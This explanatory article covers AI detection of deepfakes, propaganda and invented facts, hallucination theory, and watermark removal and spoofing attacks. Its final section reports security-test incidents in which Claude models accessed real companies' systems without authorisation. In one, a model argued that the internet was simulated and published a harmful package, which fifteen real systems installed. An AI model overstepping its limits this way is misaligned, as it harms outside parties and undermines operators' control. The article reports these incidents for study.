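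The test included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. The test was also small, and the models, which The Decoder presumes were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer current. But OpenAI did not dispute the result. Its spokesman Niko Felix told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT almost never told users this, and a confident wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

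### How trained detectors work

Developers build a detector by showing a neural network many pictures labelled real or fake and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. A typical detector gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1 and classifies it as fake if the score is above 0.5.

A detector can look for faint regularities in a picture's fine detail, invisible to people, that an image generator can leave because it does not produce pixels the way a camera does. The scene can also contain clues, such as shadows that fall in different directions or garbled lettering on a sign. Some detectors examine a picture in small patches, because an edit to one corner is easy to miss among millions of genuine pixels. Developers have also trained image-reading language models to look for such clues and explain their verdicts.

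Developers do not directly choose which differences the network learns. If all the real pictures in its training set were compressed and none of the fakes were, it might learn to recognise compression. A new generator can also leave traces the network has never seen. Platforms often shrink and compress the pictures people share, which removes much of the fine detail the detector relies on.

Researchers often measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review, lists a detector, DFDT, that scores around 99% on two controlled collections but only about 80% on WildDeepfake, a harder one. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC when tested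 on fakes that people shared on social media in 2024, a drop that would reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. No commercial product in that test reached 90% accuracy, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were well below what the sellers advertised.

Video has the same problem. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulates what happens to a clip as people share it. The researchers converted the clips to another format, halved their resolution, cut them to eight frames a second and added a fake news badge. Conventional detectors were already weak on the original clips. Language models trained to spot fake video answered "real" more often as the changes accumulated. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes they caught and the share of real clips they accepted) ended near 50%, no better than guessing.

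### Fakes that people really shared

Many test collections consist of pictures that researchers generated themselves or took from accounts that openly publish AI art. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead followed news events and online rumours. They gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. A person checked the evidence for every fake, such as an admission by its creator or a published investigation.

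The team tested ten image detectors, six language models specially trained to spot fakes, and eight general-purpose models of the kind used in chatbots. The table shows results for some of them on images cropped to remove any surrounding post.

| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real photos called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | image detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
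| FakeVLM | specialist language model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| UniGenDet | specialist language model | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | general-purpose model | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | general-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

PE-518 had averaged 95% on eight older collections, the best of the ten image detectors. All ten image detectors and all six specialists did worse here than their own averages. The image detectors averaged 58%, the specialists 60% and the general-purpose models 73%.

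General-purpose models can use facts about the world as well as visual evidence, which gives them an advantage. Given a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi responded that the sign had survived the blaze and that the letters and flames looked odd. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right for a fire.

General-purpose models also use whatever surrounds a picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a cropped version. Cropping slightly improved the image detectors' performance, but the general-purpose models caught 13 percentage points fewer fakes on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 62% to 34%. On the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the average drop was 45 points. NewsGuard's results with and without the Sora logo show the same dependence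 on such clues. Using a logo or caption to check a picture is sensible, and people do it too, but a forger can crop a picture in seconds.

The systems usually missed small edits. The collection has 20 edited photographs whose originals the researchers also found. For 17 of them, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

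Combining systems improves accuracy only some of the time. Gemini detected 45 of the 94 fakes that every image detector missed. Yu and colleagues paired image detectors with general-purpose models and flagged a picture if either system classified it as fake. But only 35 of the 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone. In the rest, extra false alarms cancelled out the gains.

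The scores could be lower or higher than the models would achieve in practice. They could be too low because the researchers switched off the general-purpose models' reasoning or set it to low where possible, and more reasoning might have helped. They could be too high because the training data may have included some of these fakes, or articles exposing them, which would not be the case for a new picture. The collection also leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed, and those may be the most convincing.

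### People and models on the same portraits

People don't set a very high standard either, though their accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), a Korean-led online study that began in 2025, asked adults to judge portraits one at a time as real or AI. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave 198 of the same portraits to 19 models. A third were photographs from a public collection, and the rest were versions of the same faces that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. Both people and models first saw four practice pictures with the answers.

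| Judge | Real photos accepted | AI portraits caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 adults | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% |

People in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. The best models of June 2026 matched young adults, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested about four weeks later, clearly beat them.

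The models' weakness was where they set the threshold for labelling a portrait AI-generated. Fable 5 separated the two kinds of portrait better than any human age group did, but its threshold was so low that it labelled nearly a quarter of the genuine photographs AI-generated. Opus 4.8 gave that label to almost every portrait, while Llama 4 Maverick gave it to almost none. On average, people of every age showed little bias towards either answer. The models were also inconsistent. Over six rounds, mostly with different practice pictures, the average model changed its answer at least once on about one in four portraits, although some of this was ordinary variation between runs.

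These results contradict the claim that machines are worse than people at telling real faces from generated ones. But each picture showed one face, with no edits or compression from sharing, and the generators were a year older than the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 23 points lower on Yu and colleagues' circulating images, though the instructions also differed.

People also do much worse on harder material. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures from the generator Midjourney and mixed them with real photographs. His 165 volunteers told them apart with an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing.

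### The best that any detector could do

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can work. They studied text, but the proof also applies to telling apart any other two kinds of thing, including real and fake pictures.

The limit on how accurately any detector can tell fake pictures from real ones depends on how much the two groups differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap, across all possible yes-or-no tests, between the share of fakes that pass and the share of real pictures that pass. TV is 0 if fakes are statistically identical to real pictures and 1 if the two groups never overlap.

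A detector's verdict is itself a test of this kind. So the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of real pictures it wrongly flags by at most TV. AUROC is the area under a graph of the first share against the second, as the detector moves from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The highest graph that the rule allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 once it gets there. The area under it gives

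AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. No detector could rank a fake above a real picture more than 68% of the time, and its balanced accuracy could not exceed 60%. The same limits apply to a person who sees only the picture, so they give no reason to think people have an ability that machines must lack.

The proof does not show how large TV is, or that it must keep shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as generators improve. Their evidence comes from artificial data and from GPT-2, an old language model whose larger versions came closer to human text. The same trend is plausible for pictures.

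Test results can give a rough minimum for TV, because a detector can reach balanced accuracy *b* only if TV is at least 2*b* − 1. Gemini's 79.2% on the circulating images implies a TV of at least 0.58 for that collection, leaving aside sampling error and any fakes Gemini had seen before. At that value, the limit on AUROC is 0.91. Image detectors that average 58% balanced accuracy fall well short of what this TV allows, so detectors could still improve a lot.

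Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one sample. Suppose that 60% of fakes and 40% of real pictures have some suspicious feature, and that no better clue exists. The total variation distance (TV) between fakes and real pictures is then 0.2, and a verdict on one picture is right 60% of the time. If an account posts 25 pictures, all real or all fake, and the checker calls them fake if most have the feature, the verdict is right about 85% of the time, rising to 98% with 101 pictures. The number of pictures needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

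The reply works well for exposing an automated account with hundreds of posts, the example Chakraborty and colleagues give, but less well for a single picture from an unknown source. The simple calculation also assumes that the pictures provide independent evidence, and a forger can weaken the calculation by mixing one fake into an album of genuine photographs.

### When fakes are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if nearly all the pictures it checks are real. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and real pictures, and it checks 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are fake. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 fakes but also wrongly flag 495 real pictures, so about 84% of the pictures it flags will be real.

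| | Flagged as fake | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged pictures, or 16%, are fake. A platform that deleted all 590 would remove about five genuine pictures for each fake.

The share of pictures that are fake, or base rate, matters as much as the detector. Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, a study with the University of Westminster, found that 24% of the fact checks the charity published involved confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier. If 24% of the pictures reaching a fact-checker were fake, 86% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The detector could therefore help someone investigating pictures that already look suspicious, but still be useless for scanning everything people upload.

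When fakes are rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every fake. If 1% of images were fake and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed as it did on Yu and colleagues' images, about 28% of its alarms would be right. Its alarms would be more reliable than the imaginary detector's, even though it misses 40% of the fakes, because it flags so few genuine photographs. FakeVLM catches slightly more fakes than Gemini, but only about 1.3% of its alarms would be right. Much of this difference doesn't show up in balanced accuracy, which gives missed fakes and false alarms equal weight.

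### Watermarks and signed records

If a picture carries a record of where it came from, a checker can use that instead of judging by appearance. One approach marks fakes when a generator makes them, and another marks genuine photographs when a camera takes them.

A visible watermark such as Sora's logo is easy to understand but easy to remove. An invisible one hides a pattern in the content. The method is simplest to explain for text. At each step, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into "green" and "red", and the generator favours green. If the two lists are equally long, an ordinary passage of 300 tokens will typically contain 150 green ones, give or take 9. A passage with 210 is almost certainly marked. Watermarking deliberately increases the TV in the detection limit without changing the text in a way readers notice.

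Google's SynthID puts an invisible mark on the company's AI images that is meant to survive cropping. When Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible watermark from five images made by Google's Nano Banana Pro, Gemini still identified all five as AI-generated. Gemini had missed most of the Sora videos, and Google told them that the company had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. Watermarks were the strongest evidence of origin for 36 of the 112 pieces of AI misinformation in Full Fact's study with Westminster.

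The other 76 cases had to be judged some other way. A watermark is useful only if the generator adds one, and a forger can choose a generator that doesn't. Attackers can also damage the mark. Sadasivan and colleagues used another program to paraphrase watermarked text repeatedly. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text, the share of watermarked text it caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. That attack applies to text, not pictures or videos, but it shows that an invisible mark is not necessarily hard to remove.

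They also showed the reverse attack, in which someone queries a watermarked model until they can infer the watermark's pattern, then writes text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. A comparable attack on an image watermark would let a politician make a genuine but embarrassing photograph test as AI-generated.

To authenticate genuine pictures with signed provenance, a camera computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a single pixel changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing programs can add signed entries listing what they changed. C2PA, an industry standard, defines a common format for these records.

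A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but a missing one is little evidence that a picture is fake. Older cameras don't sign their pictures, screenshots don't copy the signature, and many websites remove it when people upload a file. Forgers can also get a valid signature on a fake by pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows it, or by stealing a signing key.

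Even an authentic record covers only the picture, not its caption. Yu and colleagues kept genuine photographs with false captions out of their set of fakes, because a real photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without any AI. Checking the caption requires knowledge of the event, and a chatbot that gets the facts wrong can mislead people about a photograph with a valid signature.

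## False statements and invented facts

A chatbot has to judge whether a statement is false by what it knows or can look up, because text has no visual flaws like the odd shadows that can reveal a fake image. Tests of this ability seem to conflict. In the summer of 2026, chatbots rejected most of the foreign propaganda that researchers showed them, but in a 2025 study, ChatGPT could hardly tell which research claims had held up.

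### Propaganda and research claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. The testers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six rejected the premise.

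Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened by correcting the claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard, counting a failure only when nothing in the answer, or in the relevant links on the first page of results, challenged the falsehood. By that measure chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

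All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got a perfect score. NewsGuard's test with Sora videos had the same flaw.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They asked each question ten times with identical wording and compared the answers with the articles' findings. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was right 80% in mid-2025.

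A coin toss would be right half the time, so the researchers calculated how much of the distance from 50% to 100% the newer model had covered:

(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%.

This correction leaves the score too high, because journals mostly publish hypotheses that the data supported. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the unsupported ones. It could have reached 80% overall only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, even assuming it got all of those right, since (80 − 16.4) / (100 − 16.4) = 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. If the correction uses these proportions instead of a coin toss, the model's score falls from 60% to at most about 23%.

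So GPT-5 mini mostly answered yes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites earlier research which found that LLMs are more likely than people to assume a statement is true.

The model also gave inconsistent answers, though less often than some reports suggest. Asked about each hypothesis ten times, it was right every time on 72.9% of them, wrong every time on 13.9%, and gave both answers on the remaining 13.2%. HealthDay (2026) quotes a news release in which Cicek said that in several cases the ten answers split five to five.

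Much of the conflict with NPR's result comes from differences in the questions. A chatbot with web access can look up whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, but an unsupported hypothesis in a marketing journal is a prediction that experts found plausible enough to test, so judging it is closer to forecasting than to spotting a fake. Cicek and colleagues report no human score for comparison, and they accept that a study's failure to support a hypothesis doesn't prove it false. Neither model they tested was OpenAI's strongest at the time, so their result is also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

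### Why the news results vary

Tests limited to news also produce conflicting results. The *Independent*'s *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) covered an early NewsGuard audit. NewsGuard (2025) later published two years of results from its regular audits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by the group Forum AI.

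| Date | What the testers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 19 false stories from a Russian network | about a third of answers repeated the story |
| August 2024 | false claims in the news | 18% of answers repeated the claim |
| August 2025 | false claims in the news | 35% of answers repeated the claim |
| May 2026 | elections | nearly 36% of answers contained a factual error |
| July 2026 | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | about a quarter of answers failed to debunk the story |

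The rise from 18% to 35% may reflect fewer refusals rather than a decline in chatbots' ability to recognise falsehoods. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots declined to answer many questions about news and politics in 2024, but by August 2025 they answered every one. NewsGuard counted refusals as successes in its June 2024 audit. If it did the same in later audits, a chatbot that refused half the questions and got 36% of the rest wrong would have had an error rate of 18%. If it then answered every question with the same accuracy, its error rate would have risen to 36%.

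Forum AI's 36% is the share of answers with at least one factual error, whereas NPR checked only the central claims. That share can be high even when nearly all the statements are true. If each answer makes ten independent statements, and each statement is 96% likely to be right, about a third of the answers will contain an error.

The age of a claim also matters. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that models start to cite corrections once they appear. Some of the stories in NPR's test were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish. This may explain part of the better result in July 2026, so the table is poor evidence that the models themselves improved. Someone who asks about a rumour on the day it starts will probably get worse answers than NPR did.

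### Invented diseases

Testers can use invented facts, such as a disease that a researcher made up last week, to find out whether a model can detect that something is new to it. Real rumours are less suitable because a fact-checker may already have debunked them.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York tested how LLMs respond to invented medical details. According to Mount Sinai's description, quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, the team wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading LLMs without any warning. Across 300 cases and six models, the models elaborated on the invented detail about 66% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when the researchers added an instruction to be careful about unreliable details, so the models could avoid some of these mistakes when warned.

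A doctor might also assume that an unfamiliar term in a patient's file is real, because people seldom put made-up terms there on purpose. But doctors would not usually explain how to treat a disease they had never heard of.

Omar's team published a much larger test in 2026, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the main finding was that the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. The material included real hospital discharge notes and health myths from social media. The official style made the falsehood more convincing, as it did with the fake board minutes that fooled a vending-machine agent.

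Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes how she mentioned it in blogs and posted preprints (papers without peer review) online under the name of a made-up scientist at a made-up university.

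She left many clues. The scientist's name translates as "the Lying Loser". One paper states that its 50 patients don't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship *Enterprise*. Chatbots still offered bixonimania as a possible diagnosis. For someone with pink eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

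Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes this to training data, since developers train LLMs on huge copies of the web. But she also says the blogs and preprints appeared in answers almost immediately, which suggests that some chatbots found them by searching. A developer can remove a bad page from a search index in a day, but a falsehood a model has learnt may last until the company trains a new one.

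Some researchers also believed the invented disease was real and cited it in a peer-reviewed journal as an emerging condition, which then gave the chatbots a respectable source for it.

### What someone believes and what is true

A chatbot sometimes has to keep track of a person's false belief without treating it as true. A chatbot that assists a doctor, for example, needs to record that a patient thinks antibiotics cure colds. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about beliefs, knowledge and facts. In one type of question, a speaker states a belief and asks the model to confirm that he holds it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

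GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the speaker's belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. When the false belief belonged to a third person, newer models were right 95% of the time.

This last result makes it unlikely that the models lack the concept of a false belief. More probably, developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so the model corrects the belief when asked only whether the user holds it. If so, the model detected the falsehood but answered the wrong question. That is a serious fault in a medical or legal assistant, but it would depend on the model being able to tell true from false.

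### Why models make up facts

Hallucination, in which the model itself produces the falsehood, needs a different explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

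"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation from basic training, in which a model learns to imitate the text it has read. The paper proves that a model which imitates well must make certain errors, even if its training text contains no errors. The proof compares producing statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Any model that produces statements can also serve as a judge. The model gives every possible statement a probability, and the judge accepts those above a threshold of 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues imagine an exam for this judge in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. They prove that

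error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* is the number of valid statements, so *V*/*E* is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often the training text does.

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability, and a calibrated model must then put the missing probability on other statements, most of which are false. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the judge's exam.

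For example, suppose a model has read nothing about a certain woman and spreads its guesses for her birthday evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, so its error rate on the exam is 50%. The formula gives a minimum production error of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

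### Facts that appear once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can get it only from its training text. To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%, because a large number of species seen once suggests that many more remain unseen.

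If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only basic training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how often people will ask about someone it never read about. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the 20%. Two of them, δ and an allowance for the number of possible wrong answers, are usually small. The third can be large. It is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, which cuts the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 8%. For ten thousand it is about 90 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The 20% is therefore a good estimate when there are many training examples, but not a strict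 minimum.

Other errors come from how models process text. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer is in the question. The model processes the word in tokens such as "EEP", not letter by letter. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Models can also repeat mistakes in their training text.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

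Developers could use later training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how people score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and can't lose anything. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

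They propose adding an instruction to existing tests that the model should answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point when *t* is 50% and nine points when *t* is 90%. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero. The table gives the average score for guessing under each rule.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
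|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold *t*. Telling the model the penalty also lets the same system be cautious about medicine and guess more freely in a pub quiz.

### How far the theorem goes

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had basic training alone, so the theorem doesn't show that LLMs must always hallucinate. They point out that a system that used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because such a system would not imitate the training text at all, and so would be badly calibrated. But it would be of little use. The paper also cites proofs by other theorists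 that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

The proof also doesn't support the idea that predicting one word at a time causes hallucination. It applies to any system that learns to match a distribution of text, whatever its design. This weakens one argument for abandoning LLMs, because a different architecture with the same training goal would have the same minimum rate of hallucination.

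Defining a fact is also difficult. *Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala on which the 2025 paper builds. That framework defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text has no errors. Real training text has many, which can only raise the error rate. The paper also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, a simplification its authors acknowledge.

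The argument about scoring is less well supported than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that most tests reward guessing, but they don't train a model under the new scoring rules to see whether it hallucinates less. Companies choose what to reward in their own training and need not copy the scoring of public tests. They may have a commercial reason to prefer guessing, because users could leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. Chatbots went from refusing some news questions in 2024 to answering all of them in 2025, which fits the commercial explanation at least as well as the one about test scoring.

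### Does the model know when it is wrong?

To say "I don't know" at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found such signs in models' activations and in their answers to questions about their own confidence. They also reproduce OpenAI charts of GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions, which show that after basic training, the probability the model assigned to an answer closely matched how often that answer was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers.

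In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate whether they would know the answer to a question. The estimates were still informative on unfamiliar kinds of question, but the percentages no longer matched the models' real success rates. A company could use these estimates to decide which answers to check, but a threshold that works for history may fail for medicine.

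A signal of confidence is an imperfect signal of truth, because a model that has read the same myth many times may be as confident of it as of a fact. A researcher's probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as happened with the rhymes in some open models.

Asking the same question several times is an easier test, since a model that is making up a date often gives a different one next time. But this misses errors the model repeats. In Cicek and colleagues' study, about seven in ten of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers were on hypotheses it got wrong all ten times it was asked.

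### What search repairs and what it brings in

Search can supply facts that a model never learnt, such as a person's birthday or today's news, so the model doesn't have to guess them. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but say that tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing, and that search doesn't help a model count the letters in a word.

Search can also find sources the user would miss. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only existing rebuttal of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it for him. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

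Search also exposes the model to whatever people have put online. In 2024, some chatbots cited FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org, which Sankaran describes as part of a Russian disinformation network. In the 2026 test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may not have caused the failures, because a story with few good sources is harder to judge anyway. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. Propagandists can create that situation by publishing many articles on a subject that nobody else covers.

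A link beside a claim does not guarantee that the page supports it. A Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Google replied that the summaries sometimes draw on several pages. Without search, a model may invent the references themselves. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews of mental health topics with 176 references. It made up 35 of the references, and 64 of the other 141 contained errors. Cicek and colleagues mention that the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a report that contained an invented quotation and cited non-existent papers.

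A reader can catch an invented paper by searching for it, but a forged source that exists online takes more work to catch. When the testers asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

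## Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

An agent that misjudges its surroundings can do more direct harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer because it trusts a forged video, since the agent acts on the machines and people it finds. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises, and some wrote in their reasoning that the internet around them was fake.

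### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

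Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret piece of text on another machine. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't say where it could or couldn't look. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection live.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

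Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package in a public library that programmers around the world use. It first wrote that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities and because the system date was in 2026. The organisations and the date were both genuine. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 mistook the scanners among them for scripted characters.

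An unnamed research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when that machine shut down on a timer. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into a system that it mistook for another contestant's. Later it recognised that the system belonged to a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and that the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. The company was encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

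### Signs of a real network

An observation can help a model tell a real network from a simulated one only if it is more likely in one than in the other. A date later than the model's training text covers doesn't meet this condition, because that text ends months before anyone uses the model, and the clock in real use will nearly always show such a date. Mythos 5 should have expected one on the real internet. Unfamiliar certificates are weak evidence for the same reason. A certificate is a signed statement that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it, and websites and the authorities that sign for them renew their certificates after a model's training ends.

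The research model looked more carefully, using about 50,000 tokens to deliberate and run tests after it lost its target. It found that one certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the one published for the real authority. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

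The false instruction gave all three models a good reason to believe at first that they were in a simulation. Bayes' rule shows how quickly evidence should outweigh that reason. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely each new sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model initially puts the chance that its connection is real at 1 in 1,000, then sees independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten such signs raise the chance to about 50%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its run.

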